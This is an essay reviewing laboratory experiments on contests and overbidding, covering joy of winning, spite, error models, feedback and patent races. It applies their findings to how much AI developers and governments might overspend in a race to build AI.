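Rank-order tournaments have produced the results closest to theory. Bull, Schotter and Weigelt ran the first such experiment in 1987 and found that average effort was near the predicted level. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that overbidding is generally lower in tournaments than in lotteries or all-pay auctions, and that participants differ less from one another. If luck affects an AI race as it affects a tournament, we have less reason to expect overinvestment than the lottery experiments imply.

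The timing of decisions also affects spending. When Nelson and Ryvkin had three players move in turn, each seeing what earlier players had spent, total spending was only 9% above equilibrium, a difference that was not statistically significant. The total was lower than when all three moved at once, although theory predicts it should be higher.

That result is unusual, because contest theory generally predicts the direction of a change in spending better than the level. In a shorter 2018 review, Sheremeta reports that total spending rises with the value of the prize and the number of competitors, and falls when luck matters more, as the theory predicts. Laboratory overbidding is therefore no reason to discard rational models' predictions about the effect of a larger prize or another competitor.

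### The spread between individuals

People in identical positions spend very different amounts in lottery contests, although in equilibrium they would all spend the same, and each person's spending also varies from round to round. In the Amsterdam lottery sessions, bids ranged from 1 to 15, even though nobody could profit from a bid above 12. The most common bid was 3, the equilibrium, and the median was 4. The average was higher, at 5.05, because some subjects bid far more. But overbidding is not confined to a small minority, since almost 80% of participants spent more than the equilibrium in one experiment that Sheremeta's 2018 review describes.

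Attitudes to risk account for some of the spread in spending. In several experiments in Sheremeta's earlier review, people who disliked risk spent less. People who were especially averse to losses also spent less, though still more than the equilibrium. Price and Sheremeta found that women spent 25% more than men, and that subjects who called religion very important in their daily lives spent 26% less than others. But Nelson and Ryvkin found no consistent effect of gender, field of study or self-described competitiveness. Subjects who have just won also tend to spend more in the next round, although the earlier draw doesn't affect the next one.

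Whole sessions differ for the same reason. Potters and colleagues ran five sessions of the lottery contest under identical rules, and the average overbidding rate ranged from 30% to 113%.

The spread is even wider with only a few competitors. The average of four randomly drawn Amsterdam lottery bids would typically differ from 5.05 by about 1.65. An average that far below 5.05 would exceed the equilibrium by 13%, and one that far above would exceed it by 123%. Spending in a race between four AI developers could therefore be far from the laboratory average even if the people in charge behaved exactly like the students.

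## Testing for joy of winning and spite

Some people may spend more than the equilibrium amount because they enjoy winning or dislike seeing a rival do well. Whether they are acting on these motives or making mistakes matters for AI developers, because a large company can hire analysts to correct its mistakes, but the analysts won't stop its leaders from wanting to win. Both motives can be added to the formula for the lottery contest, which then gives predictions that experimenters can check.

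### Joy of winning as a larger prize

Suppose that winning is worth w to each player in addition to the prize money, V. A player who spends x while the others together spend S then has an expected payoff of

(V + w) · x/(x + S) − x

This is the original contest with a prize of V + w instead of V, so in equilibrium each of the n players spends

(n − 1)(V + w)/n²

and the overbidding rate is w/V. With four players, a prize of 120 and a w of 30, each player spends 28.1 instead of 22.5, an excess of 25%. The rate would be the same with two players or ten.

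Strictly speaking, w is the difference between how it feels to win and how it feels to lose, so someone who hates losing but takes no pleasure in winning can spend as much as someone who enjoys winning. Sheremeta noted in the 2013 review that no contest experiment had yet separated the two feelings.

How much joy of winning matters for large prizes depends on whether w grows with V. Suppose that winning a $2 contest gives people satisfaction worth $1, so that they overbid by 50%. If winning a $200 contest is also worth an extra $1, they will overbid by only 0.5%, and in a contest for billions the effect will be negligible. If the satisfaction is always worth half the prize, they will overbid by 50% however large the prize is. But then the head of a company competing for $100 billion would have to spend as though victory itself were worth another $50 billion. In *Behavior in Contests*, Sheremeta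 (2014) treats the way w depends on the prize and the number of competitors as an open question.

### Bidding for a prize of zero

One way to measure joy of winning is to have subjects bid for a prize worth nothing. In *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, Sheremeta (2010) had subjects play 30 rounds of a four-player lottery contest for a prize of 120 francs, the laboratory's currency, worth about $2. After 60 rounds of contests in all, subjects made a final bid for a prize of zero. Sheremeta told them in the instructions that they would have to pay whatever they bid and that the winner would receive no money.

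More than 40% of the subjects bid anyway. About 30% bid between 1 and 30 francs, and about 12% bid more than that. Those who bid more for nothing had also tended to bid more for the real prize, with a rank correlation of 0.31. (A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one.)

The averages fit the theory closely. According to the formula, a player's bid for a prize should equal the ordinary equilibrium bid plus the player's bid when there is no prize. The average bid for no prize was 11.8 francs, which implies that winning itself was worth 62.9 francs, or just over a dollar. Subjects should therefore have bid 22.5 + 11.8 = 34.3 francs for the real prize, and they bid 34.1. On these figures, joy of winning accounts for the whole overbidding rate of 52%.

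The fit is much worse for individuals. The 58% of subjects who bid nothing for the zero prize showed no sign of joy of winning, yet they bid an average of 31.3 in the contests with a prize, 39% above the equilibrium. Against three rivals who each spend 34.1, a player who cares only about money does best by spending about 8.5. Joy of winning may explain why some people spend more than others, but something else made this majority overbid.

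The zero-prize bids may also measure something other than joy of winning. Sheremeta acknowledges that subjects may have felt obliged to bid because the experimenter had asked them for a number. People who misjudge their bids for a real prize might also misjudge them when the prize is zero, which would produce the correlation without any joy of winning. Boredom and habit could have the same effect. After 60 rounds, a subject might enter another bid without much thought, and someone used to bidding 60 would probably enter a higher number than someone used to bidding 10.

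The best evidence against confusion comes from a quiz on the instructions that subjects took before they started. Those who answered more questions correctly spent less in the contests. But after adjusting for quiz scores, each extra franc that a subject bid for the zero prize was still associated with about 0.26 francs more spending on a real prize, compared with 0.28 before the adjustment. The subjects also had plenty of practice before the zero-prize contest. Neither point rules out boredom or habit, and practice might make habit more likely. The bids were also cheap, since 30 francs was worth only 50 cents.

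The same experiment included a two-stage contest. The four players competed in pairs, and the two winners met in a final for the 120 francs. In equilibrium, total spending is 90 francs in both formats, but subjects spent a total of 136 in the one-stage contest and 170 in the two-stage contest. Joy of winning could explain the difference, because the two-stage format gives players two chances to enjoy a win. If the enjoyment of each win is worth 62.9 francs, each player should spend 27.1 in the opening stage and each finalist 45.7 in the final. On average, they spent 18.9 and 47.4. Sheremeta suggests that players spent less than predicted in the opening stage because they did not look ahead to the pleasure of winning the final.

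Another explanation is that big spenders are more likely to reach the final. To test this, Sheremeta ran extra sessions in which a computer chose the opening bids at random from those that earlier subjects had made, so the finalists were an ordinary sample of the subjects. Their average spending in the final fell to 35.3 francs, 18% above the equilibrium of 30. If everyone had valued a win at 62.9 francs, average spending would have stayed near 45.7. Eagerness to win therefore varies between people, and competition selects for it or for a tendency to overbid by mistake. Today's leading AI developers have also come through earlier rounds of competition, so they may be more eager to win than a typical company.

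Several other teams have replicated the zero-prize result. Mago and co-authors, for example, found that 51% of subjects bid for a prize of zero. The proportion was much lower in an experiment with larger groups.

### When winning affects the losers

In most contest experiments, the losers have no reason to care who wins. Boosey and Brown, in *Contests with network-based externalities*, changed this by letting a win help or harm some of the losers. They had 330 students at Florida State University compete in groups of six. In each round, every player received 800 tokens, worth $2, and could spend them trying to win a prize of 500 tokens. Each loser connected to the winner also lost 400 tokens in some rounds and gained 400 in others.

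When all six players were connected to one another, the results were as follows:

| Effect of a win on each loser | Winner's advantage over a loser | Equilibrium spending | Observed spending | Excess in tokens | Overbidding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 400 | 900 | 125.0 | 180.3 | 55.3 | 44% |
| None | 500 | 69.4 | 123.4 | 53.9 | 78% |
| Gains 400 | 100 | 13.9 | 53.9 | 40.0 | 288% |

Subjects spent more when more was at stake, as the theory predicts. If joy of winning were proportional to the money at stake, the overbidding rate would have been the same in every row, whereas a fixed amount would have made the excess in tokens the same. The excess changed much less than the rate, so the results are much closer to a fixed amount. The implied w is about 398 tokens when a win harmed the losers, 388 when it did not affect them and 288 when it helped them.

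This is weak evidence about large prizes, because subjects saw a prize of 500 tokens on their screens in all three cases. Joy of winning did not follow the underlying stakes, but it could still have been proportional to the displayed prize.

Boosey and Brown also ran a zero-prize contest at the end of each session. Only 22% of subjects bid anything, and half of those bid a single token, worth a quarter of a cent. The few who bid more than 100 tokens had spent an average of 346 in the opening rounds, compared with 175 for those who bid zero. This supports the idea that a small group of people care a great deal about winning. But even the subjects who bid zero had spent two and a half times the equilibrium of 69.4 in those opening rounds.

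Joy of winning, as measured by the average bid for a prize worth nothing, can explain only part of the overbidding here, unlike in Sheremeta's experiment. Even if everyone who bid more than 100 tokens for that prize had bid all 800, the average for the whole sample would have been no more than about 38 tokens. When a win had no effect on the losers, subjects in the later rounds spent 45 to 77 tokens more than the equilibrium, depending on the network.

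Joy of winning also seemed to matter less when winning helped others. In the groups where everyone had the same number of connections, each extra token that a subject bid for a prize worth nothing was associated with about 0.7 tokens of extra spending in the ordinary contest, and about the same when a win harmed the losers. When a win helped the losers, the figure was about 0.5.

Results differed in a star-shaped network, where one central player was connected to the other five, who were connected only to the center. When a win harmed connected losers, a victory for the central player cost the group 2,000 tokens, while a victory for anyone else cost it 400. The outer players overbid by 141% in this case, compared with 106% when a win had no effect on others and 58% when it helped them. The central player's spending was not significantly above the equilibrium when a win was harmful.

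Boosey and Brown suggest that the outer players were trying to prevent the outcome that would hurt the most people. Some groups also behaved generously when a win helped others. In equilibrium, the central player should then spend nothing and benefit from someone else's victory. Five of the 18 central players instead regularly spent 100 tokens or more, and the outer players in their groups held back, which made it more likely that everyone would benefit. The experiment's design cannot rule out other explanations. For example, a selfish central player would also spend less after seeing the outer players overspend. But the results suggest that spending alone is a poor guide to a competitor's motive, since people may spend heavily to protect others as well as to beat them.

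### Spite as a concern with rivals' payoffs

A spiteful player counts a rival's gain as a personal loss. Suppose that each player subtracts s times the rivals' average payoff from their own. If p = x/(x + S) is the player's chance of winning, the rivals together expect V(1 − p) − S, and the player tries to maximise

V · p − x − s · [V(1 − p) − S]/(n − 1)

The player cannot control S. Leaving out the terms that do not depend on the player's own spending gives

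V · (1 + s/(n − 1)) · p − x

This is again the original contest with a larger prize, so each player spends

(n − 1)/n² · V · (1 + s/(n − 1)) = (n − 1 + s)V/n²

and the overbidding rate is s/(n − 1). The number of players matters because a player who gains one percentage point of winning probability takes it from all the rivals together. With one rival, that rival loses the whole point. With eight, each loses an eighth of a point on average, which is much less satisfying to a spiteful player.

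In a group of a given size, spite and joy of winning can have the same effect on spending. For example, if four players competing for 120 overbid by 20%, they might each value winning itself at 24 or have a spite parameter s of 0.6. An experimenter can't tell which from the bids alone.

Spite also reduces spiteful players' own profits. Each player's expected profit is (1 − s)V/n², so in the four-player contest it falls from 7.5 with no spite to 3.75 when s is 0.5, and to zero when s is 1. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, prove for two players that mutual spite can only lower the contestants' material payoffs, while mutual altruism can only raise them. In other games, mutual spite could raise payoffs and mutual altruism could lower them.

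When s is 1, each player spends V/n and the group spends the whole prize. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2004), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests*, derive this behavior without assuming that anyone is spiteful. They look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no alternative can outperform once everybody has adopted it. Strategies are judged by their payoff relative to others, so one can succeed even if it lowers everyone's payoff.

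In the four-player example, a player who raises spending from the equilibrium of 22.5 to 30 makes 6.9 instead of 7.5, but comes out ahead of the rivals, who now make only 5.2 each. If the most successful behavior spreads, spending will rise until everyone spends 30 and makes nothing. At that point, a player who spends 36 loses 1.7 while the others lose 1.4 each, and one who cuts back to 24 makes 1.3 while the others make 1.6 each. Neither change gives the player an advantage over the others, so spending stays at 30.

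Evolution could also push total spending above the value of the prize if there are increasing returns to spending, meaning that the power in the contest formula is above 1. Leininger points out in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that this cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium where a finite number of players choose fixed amounts. With a power of 1.2 and four players, the evolutionarily stable amount is 36 each, or 144 in total, and each player loses 6 on average. Sano (2009) objects in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests* that players are unlikely to keep imitating the most successful competitor when doing so can leave them worse off than an individually rational player would accept. In this example, they could avoid the loss by spending nothing.

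The evolutionary argument is most relevant where competitors survive or earn rewards by outperforming one another. A manager whose bonus depends on beating the average competitor has the same incentive as a player with an s of 1, even without feeling ill will towards anyone.

### Direct tests of spite

To test whether people in contests are spiteful, researchers have measured subjects' attitudes separately and compared them with their bids. In *The appearance of homo rivalis*, Herrmann and Orzen (2008) begin by noting that heavy spending could also come from a concern for fairness. Someone who dislikes ending up with less than others may spend more to avoid falling behind, without wishing to get ahead. Sheremeta counts their experiment among several that link overbidding to spite or to a dislike of inequality. In another, Balafoutas and co-authors had subjects choose between pairs of payments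 to themselves and another person. Those whose choices were spiteful or inequality-averse worked harder in a contest based on a real task.

Mago and co-authors estimated a model that included both joy of winning and concern about relative payoffs. They found that 67% of subjects behaved as though they wanted to earn more than the rest of the group. Subjects also spent less when they could see photographs of their rivals. The photographs did not change the prize or the odds, which suggests that feelings towards the other players affect spending.

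Kirchkamp and Mill (2019), in *Spite vs. risk*, tested spite against a rival explanation, attitudes to risk. They used a second-price all-pay auction between two bidders because spite and risk aversion should have opposite effects on bids in it. The higher bidder wins, but both pay the lower bid. A spiteful bidder can therefore bid more to make the winner pay more. A risk-averse bidder should bid less, because a higher bid means a larger loss if the other bidder wins.

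For example, suppose each bidder knows only their own value for the prize, and any value between 0 and 100 is equally likely. In equilibrium, someone who values the prize at 50 bids about 19. If both bidders count a quarter of the winner's gain as a personal loss when they lose, that bid rises to about 30. Spite can lower the equilibrium bid for people who value the prize very highly, while risk aversion lowers it at every value.

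Kirchkamp and Mill measured their subjects' spite and risk aversion, and found that spite better explained bidding in this auction. Risk aversion was the better predictor in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where only the winner pays and both spite and risk aversion should raise bids. The importance of spite therefore seems to depend on the rules. In the all-pay format, a losing bidder can directly increase what the winner pays. In a lottery contest or an AI race, competitors can hurt rivals mainly by beating them, so the result does not show how much spite adds to spending there. Kirchkamp and Mill also cite an auction experiment by Andreoni and co-authors that produced evidence against joy of winning.

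### What happens when competitors join

Spite and joy of winning differ in what they predict when the number of players changes. If s is at most 1, meaning that people care no more about a rival's money than their own, the overbidding rate from spite cannot exceed 1/(n − 1). Joy of winning predicts the same rate for any number of players. The table compares both predictions with the rates from the group-size experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy in Sheremeta's 2013 review:

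| Players | Most that spite can explain (s = 1) | Joy of winning, set to match two players | Observed | Value of s needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 30% | 30% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 33% | 30% | 61% | 1.8 |
| 9 | 12.5% | 30% | 230% | 18.4 |

Spite could easily explain the two-player result, but its effect should shrink as players join, whereas the observed rate rises. To match the nine-player result, people would have to care 18 times as much about lowering their rivals' average payoff as about raising their own. If players instead subtract s times each rival's payoff from their own, the predicted rate is s for any number of players, so this version doesn't predict the increase either.

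Spite may still explain overspending in small groups, even though it fails to in large ones. In a race between two governments, spite could double spending relative to the equilibrium. Among five equally matched companies, it could add at most 25%, provided that each company cares about its rivals' average payoff. Spite is therefore a more plausible cause of heavy overspending in a contest between the United States and China than in one among several American developers.

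Joy of winning comes closer to the observed pattern, but it predicts a constant rate of overbidding, which cannot explain a rise from 30% to 230%. Adding spite does not explain the rise either, because the predicted rate, w/V + s/(n − 1), falls as players join. In Sheremeta's 2010 experiment, overbidding also rose with the number of players, on a smaller scale. Subjects overbid by 52% in the four-player contest. In a session where 12 subjects played in pairs for the same prize of 120, they spent 33.5 on average, only 12% above the equilibrium.

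The theory can explain the rise if people enjoy winning more when they beat more rivals, a possibility Sheremeta allows for. If the enjoyment is proportional to the number of rivals, matching the 30% rate for two players gives predictions of 90% for four and 240% for nine. The prediction is too high for four but close to the observed 230% for nine. However, this version needs independent evidence, because almost any pattern would fit if w could change freely with the number of players. The zero-prize contests offer a rough check. If people enjoyed beating five rivals more than beating three, a larger share should have bid in Boosey and Brown's groups of six than in Sheremeta's groups of four. The share was about half as large, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

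## Testing for mistakes and slow learning

Simple mistakes can explain why the overbidding rate rises with the number of players, which neither joy of winning nor spite easily explains. If mistakes cause most of the overbidding, it should shrink as competitors gain experience and pay for good advice, and student subjects would be a poor guide to how AI developers behave.

### How errors add up to overspending

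Mistakes tend to raise average spending rather than cancel out, because the equilibrium bid is usually near the bottom of the range of possible bids. Suppose that each player in the four-player contest for a prize of 120 has 120 to spend. The equilibrium bid is 22.5, so a player can underbid by at most 22.5 but overbid by as much as 97.5. Someone who didn't understand the rules and picked an amount at random would spend 60 on average. In general, players who choose at random overbid on average whenever half their endowment exceeds the equilibrium bid.

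Most subjects are neither perfectly rational nor completely confused. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, covers the cases in between. It is a prediction in which players make mistakes, and costlier mistakes are rarer. In the usual version, the probability that a player spends x is

exp(λ · u(x)) / Σ exp(λ · u(y))

where u(x) is the expected payoff from spending x, and the sum covers every amount y that the player could choose. The parameter λ measures how precisely players respond to money. When λ is zero, every amount is equally likely. As λ grows, players almost always choose the most profitable amount. If λ is 0.57 per dollar, a player is 1.8 times as likely to choose an option as one that pays a dollar less on average, and 17 times as likely to choose it as one that pays five dollars less. The payoffs u(x) take into account that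 rivals make mistakes of the same kind.

Mistakes are cheap in a lottery contest because, as Sheremeta notes, a player's expected payoff changes little near the equilibrium. If three players spend 22.5 each and the fourth spends 45, the fourth still earns 3 on average, compared with 7.5 from spending 22.5. At the exchange rate in Sheremeta's 2010 experiment, that mistake would cost about 7.5 cents. It is also hard to learn from experience, since a player who spends far too much may win the prize, while one who spends the right amount usually loses.

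### Changing the endowment and the number of players

Mistakes can explain why subjects in Sheremeta's *Contest Design* (2009) spent more when they had a larger endowment. They competed in groups of four for a prize of 120, and spent 29.3 on average with an endowment of 60 and 21.0 with an endowment of 40. Players who chose at random would average 30 and 20. The equilibrium is 22.5, so mistakes should cause overspending with the larger endowment and underspending with the smaller one. If everyone instead valued winning itself at 36, on top of the prize, they would spend 29.3 with either endowment.

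The lower limit might also have restrained the people who were keenest to win. A limit of 40 cuts the high-endowment group's maximum bid of 60 by 20, so this alone could lower the average by 8.3 only if more than 40% of that group's bids were at the maximum.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 12 subjects had the lower endowment, and Sheremeta cautions that people with less money may be less willing to spend it. Price and Sheremeta found that subjects spent less when they had earned their endowments, and when they received the money in installments instead of as a lump sum. Neither change should matter to someone choosing at random.

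*Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* (Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, 2013) lists an earlier experiment by Shupp in which subjects more clearly underspent. Four players with 40 each competed for a prize of 144. In equilibrium each player would have spent 27, and players choosing at random would have spent 20 on average. Subjects spent about 18 in one version and 19 in another. Joy of winning and spite cannot push spending below the equilibrium, and random mistakes alone would not push it below 20. Some subjects may also have disliked the risk.

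Errors can explain why overspending rises with group size, because equilibrium spending per player falls as players join, while a player choosing at random still spends half the endowment on average. *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2013) reports an experiment in which 156 subjects in Pittsburgh each had 1,200 tokens per round. Random players would spend 600 on average, which is 140% above the equilibrium with two players, 220% above it with four and 508% above it with nine. The subjects overspent by less than that, at 30%, 61% and 230%, but their overspending also rose with group size.

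| Players | Equilibrium | Observed average | Quantal response average | Fitted λ (per dollar) | Changes in the profitable direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 345 | 0.64 | 65% |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 307 | 0.57 | 58% |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 321 | 0.32 | 49% |

(Spending in tokens. Sheremeta's review gives slightly different averages for two and four players.)

Lim and colleagues fitted λ separately for each group size, which makes the close match between the observed and predicted averages less impressive. They statistically rejected a single λ for all three sizes. Even with a constant λ, the model predicts that overbidding rises with the number of players. The fitted λ also fell as groups grew, which means that decisions became less precise.

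The last column gives more direct evidence of this. It shows how often subjects who changed their spending from one round to the next moved towards the most profitable response to their rivals' previous spending. They did so 65% of the time in two-player contests, but no more often than chance in nine-player contests. The most profitable choice in the nine-player contest was to spend nothing, but the average player spent 326 tokens for expected winnings of 111, an expected loss of $2.15 in any round that counted for payment.

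### How much overbidding survives practice

Most contest experiments last 30 rounds or fewer, and subjects are usually still overbidding heavily at the end. Fallucchi and colleagues' list includes a two-player contest by Fonseca in which the overbidding rate was 100% over 30 rounds and 71% in the last ten. In another, by Abbink and co-authors, it was 105% over 20 rounds and 79% in the last five. Kong split subjects by loss aversion. In the less loss-averse group, the rate was slightly lower in the last ten rounds (52%) than over all 30 (56%), while in the more loss-averse group it was higher in the last ten (36%) than overall (28%). Lim and colleagues found no significant trend with two or four players and only weak evidence of a decline with nine, but their experiment lasted only ten rounds, which left little time to learn.

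Fallucchi and colleagues had 123 students at the University of Nottingham play 60 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, every player received 1,000 points and could spend them on a contest for another 1,000. The equilibrium was for each player to spend 222. Some groups played an ordinary lottery. In others, each player received a share of the prize equal to their share of total spending, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged for risk-neutral players. In half the groups in each format, players learned only their own earnings after each round. In the rest, they also saw what their rivals had spent and earned.

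| Format | Feedback | Excess, rounds 1–30 | Excess, rounds 31–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Own earnings only | 73% | 67% |
| Lottery | Everyone's spending and earnings | 37% | 13% |
| Shared prize | Own earnings only | 26% | −2% |
| Shared prize | Everyone's spending and earnings | 33% | 19% |

Practice nearly eliminated excess spending in two cases but made little difference in the lottery with limited feedback. Over the last 30 rounds of that lottery, 70% of subjects ended up with less than they would have had by spending nothing. They knew whether they had won but not what their rivals had spent, so they could not work out their best response. In a shared-prize contest, players can infer their rivals' total spending from what they themselves spent and earned.

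Full feedback had the opposite effect when players shared the prize, because it let them copy whoever had earned the most. As long as total spending is below the value of the prize, each point spent returns more than a point, so the biggest spender earns the most. If everyone copies that player, total spending rises towards the full value of the prize, as in the evolutionary model. In the lottery, subjects with full feedback copied recent winners to some extent, but they responded about twice as strongly to the most profitable choice.

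Even useful feedback worked slowly. In the lottery with full feedback, the excess was still about 50% over the first 20 rounds. This may be why Mago and co-authors found similar excesses with full feedback (89%) and without it (94%) in a four-player lottery that lasted 20 rounds.

Competitors may not share information even when sharing it would help them all. In a follow-up to the Nottingham lottery, players could buy tickets that were either visible to everyone or hidden, at the same price. They hid the vast majority of their spending, and the group overspent about as much as when feedback was limited.

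According to Sheremeta, subjects in an experiment by Masiliūnas and co-authors overbid less against computer opponents whose choices they knew in advance. This fits the view that people overbid partly because it is hard to work out what their rivals will do, but a lack of spite could also explain the result, since most people have no wish to harm a computer.

### Costs, prize sharing and default bids

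Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, varied both how players received the prize and the cost of competing. In the experiment, 144 students played 30 rounds in changing groups of four for a prize of 80. They chose how much effort to make, and the equilibrium effort was 15 in every version. In half the sessions, each unit of effort cost one unit of money. In the others, the cost was effort squared, divided by 30, so each extra unit cost more than the last.

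| Format | Cost of effort | Average effort | Excess effort, all rounds | Excess effort, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Constant | 26.2 | 75% | 68% |
| Shared prize | Constant | 23.0 | 53% | 35% |
| Lottery | Rising | 29.0 | 93% | 84% |
| Shared prize | Rising | 17.7 | 18% | 10% |

(The last column follows from the study's regressions.)

Players did most of their learning in the first half of the experiment. Sharing the prize greatly reduced effort when costs were rising, but its effect was not statistically significant at the 5% level when costs were constant. Sharing has several possible benefits that the experiment could not separate. It should weaken the joy of winning because nobody clearly wins, and it also exposes players to less risk and gives them a more accurate sense of what their spending achieves.

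Rising costs discouraged very high effort, as expected. But they also made small amounts of effort cheaper, so people who might otherwise have stayed out of the lottery joined in. With rising costs, most subjects chose between 20 and 30. Quantal response equilibrium, which models random error, predicts that the most common choice will be below 15, so random error cannot explain all of the excess.

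When costs are rising, the amount of excess effort understates how much money is wasted. Players in the lottery with rising costs spent 39.4 on average, more than five times the equilibrium cost of 7.5. Even in the shared-prize version with rising costs, where behavior looked most rational, they spent 12.9, which is 72% above equilibrium. If each additional improvement in an AI system costs more than the last, a developer could similarly spend far more than is rational even when its effort is close to the rational level.

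A hint about how much to spend can also backfire. In *Overbidding in contests*, Sylwestrzak (2025) had 222 people in Poland compete online in opposing teams of three. Each member had 1,000 tokens per round and would receive another 1,000 if the team won, or a proportion of that amount in the shared-prize version. In equilibrium, each team spends 250 tokens in total. For some teams, the bid box already contained a 1, which members could accept or replace.

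This default reduced average team spending from 1,466 to 1,176 when teams shared the prize, but in the winner-take-all contest, spending was higher with the default (1,681) than without it (1,371). Members in the winner-take-all contest spent their entire endowment in 23% of decisions with the default and 7% without it. Sylwestrzak suggests that a low number may have encouraged people to outdo it. But only eight to eleven pairs of teams played each version, so a few aggressive pairs could have had a large effect. Three people choosing at random would have spent 1,500 between them on average, which is not far from any of the four averages.

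Some people may overspend because they act on their first thought. In *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, Sheremeta measured impulsiveness with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. Sheremeta summarized the results in a 2018 review, calling impulsiveness possibly one of the most important causes of overbidding. But the test also requires some arithmetic, so a low score could reflect trouble with calculation. An adviser could correct a miscalculation, but would be less help to a leader who commits money before asking for advice.

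### Overconfidence and other misjudgments

Competitors can also calculate correctly from false beliefs. If a player expects rivals to spend a total of S on a prize worth V, the most profitable amount to spend is

√(V · S) − S

In a lottery contest for a prize worth V, a player's profit-maximizing spending is highest when rivals spend V/4 in total, and it then also equals V/4. No belief about rivals' spending can therefore justify spending more than that. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, this limit was 250 tokens, and average spending exceeded it in groups of every size.

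Sheremeta argues that wrong beliefs cannot explain overbidding, because a player who expects rivals to spend more or less than the equilibrium amount should spend less. This argument holds with two players but not with four. Someone competing for 120 who expects three rivals to spend a total of 30, instead of the equilibrium 67.5, should spend 30 instead of 22.5. Mistaken beliefs could therefore cause overspending of up to 33% with four players and 153% with nine. But Sheremeta also points out that people overspend even when they can see a rival's bid before choosing their own.

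Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, model players who overestimate the effect of their own spending. Each believes that one unit of their own money is as effective as k units of a rival's, where k is greater than 1. They know that their rivals think the same way, but believe the rivals are wrong. In the lottery contest, each player then spends

k(n − 1)V/(k + n − 1)²

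With k equal to 1, this is the ordinary equilibrium. The excess for other values is as follows:

| Value of k | Two players | Four players | Nine players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −11% | +28% | +62% |
| 3 | −25% | +33% | +101% |
| 8 | −60% | +6% | +153% |

With two players, overconfidence always lowers spending, because each side feels so likely to win that extra effort seems unnecessary. With more players, a little overconfidence raises spending, because an unlikely win starts to seem worth pursuing. If each of n players believes their money is k times as effective as a rival's, spending peaks when k is n − 1, where each expects an even chance of winning. Spending then falls as k rises, and it drops below the equilibrium without overconfidence once k exceeds (n − 1)², which is nine with four players.

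Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also find that overconfidence always attracts more entrants, and that mildly overconfident players can drive rational ones out of a contest. With five players, total spending reaches the full value of the prize when k is about 1.5. But overestimating your own effectiveness has the same effect as underestimating your rivals' spending, so even in this model no player spends more than a quarter of the prize. Nobody has tested the theory in a laboratory.

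Overconfidence can raise or lower spending, depending on its type. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite earlier work by Ludwig and co-authors in which a player who underestimates the cost of effort spends more, even against a single rival. A government that thinks its AI researchers are unusually talented might therefore spend less in a two-country race, while one that underestimates the cost of the next system might overspend.

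Misjudging probabilities is another possible cause. People tend to give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones, which Baharad and Nitzan proposed could lead to overbidding in large contests. With the standard estimate of this bias that Sheremeta's review uses, players would spend about half the equilibrium amount in a contest with two players, 43% less than equilibrium with four, 14% less with nine, and slightly more than equilibrium with 15. The bias therefore cannot explain the overspending in most laboratory contests, which have four players or fewer.

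### Which errors experienced firms would correct

An AI developer can afford much better analysis than a student subject who has an hour to earn a few dollars, but it gets less practice. A company that makes one major investment decision a year would take 30 years to make as many decisions as a subject in a typical 30-round experiment. Its executives can learn from other companies' histories, but technology and competitors change between decisions, whereas laboratory subjects play the same game each round.

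The quality of feedback may matter more than the amount of experience. If AI developers compete for a single prize and hide their spending, the closest case in Nottingham is the lottery with limited feedback, where excess spending was still 67% after 30 rounds. If they compete for shares of a market and can see how spending affects revenue, the closest case is the shared prize with limited feedback, where the excess disappeared. Whether AI developers will learn to stop overspending therefore depends partly on how close the market is to winner-take-all.

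The table compares the three main explanations for overbidding in a lottery contest, assuming that the joy of winning does not depend on the number of rivals and that spiteful players care about their rivals' average payoff.

| Change | Joy of winning | Spite | Error | Laboratory evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More players | Same overbidding rate | Lower rate | Higher rate | Usually higher |
| Larger endowment | No change unless the old limit restrained bids | No change unless the old limit restrained bids | More spending | More spending, perhaps only up to a point |
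| More practice | Little change | Little change | Less overbidding | A gradual fall, often leaving an excess of 50% or more |
| More feedback about rivals | Little change | Possibly more overbidding, since players can see who is ahead | Less overbidding | A large fall over 60 rounds, but little difference over 20 |
| Experienced firms with good advisers | Excess persists if leaders want to win | Excess persists, especially with few rivals | Excess shrinks if decisions recur and feedback is clear | No direct test in these student experiments |

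## Choosing experiments that resemble a race over time

Most laboratory contests end after a single round of spending, whereas AI companies compete for years and can partly track one another's progress through the models they release. In a long race, a rational competitor who falls far enough behind should stop spending, and the leader can then slow down. In experiments on patent races and other long contests, people follow this pattern only in part. Those who fall behind often keep spending when they should give up, so overspending can be largest in races where theory predicts little spending.

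### Why a distant follower should give up

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a model in which two players race to collect 16 points of knowledge. The first to finish wins 20 units of money, and players who tie share the prize. In each round, both players choose how hard to work at the same time. Low effort costs 0.2 and adds one point, while high effort costs 0.8 and adds two. If both invest in the same round, each also gains an extra point from the other's research (a knowledge spillover). Each player can see everything the other did in earlier rounds.

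The equilibrium depends only on the gap between the players. When they are level, both choose high effort. If they both start from zero, they finish together after six rounds and spend 4.8 each. When the gap is one point, both players randomize. When the gap is at least two points, the follower gives up and the leader continues at low effort. A leader who starts with two points needs 14 rounds to finish and spends 2.8.

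The follower gives up because one round of high effort would not close a two-point gap if the leader keeps working, and the leader would see the extra effort and could match it. A two-point head start therefore reduces total spending from 9.6 to 2.8.

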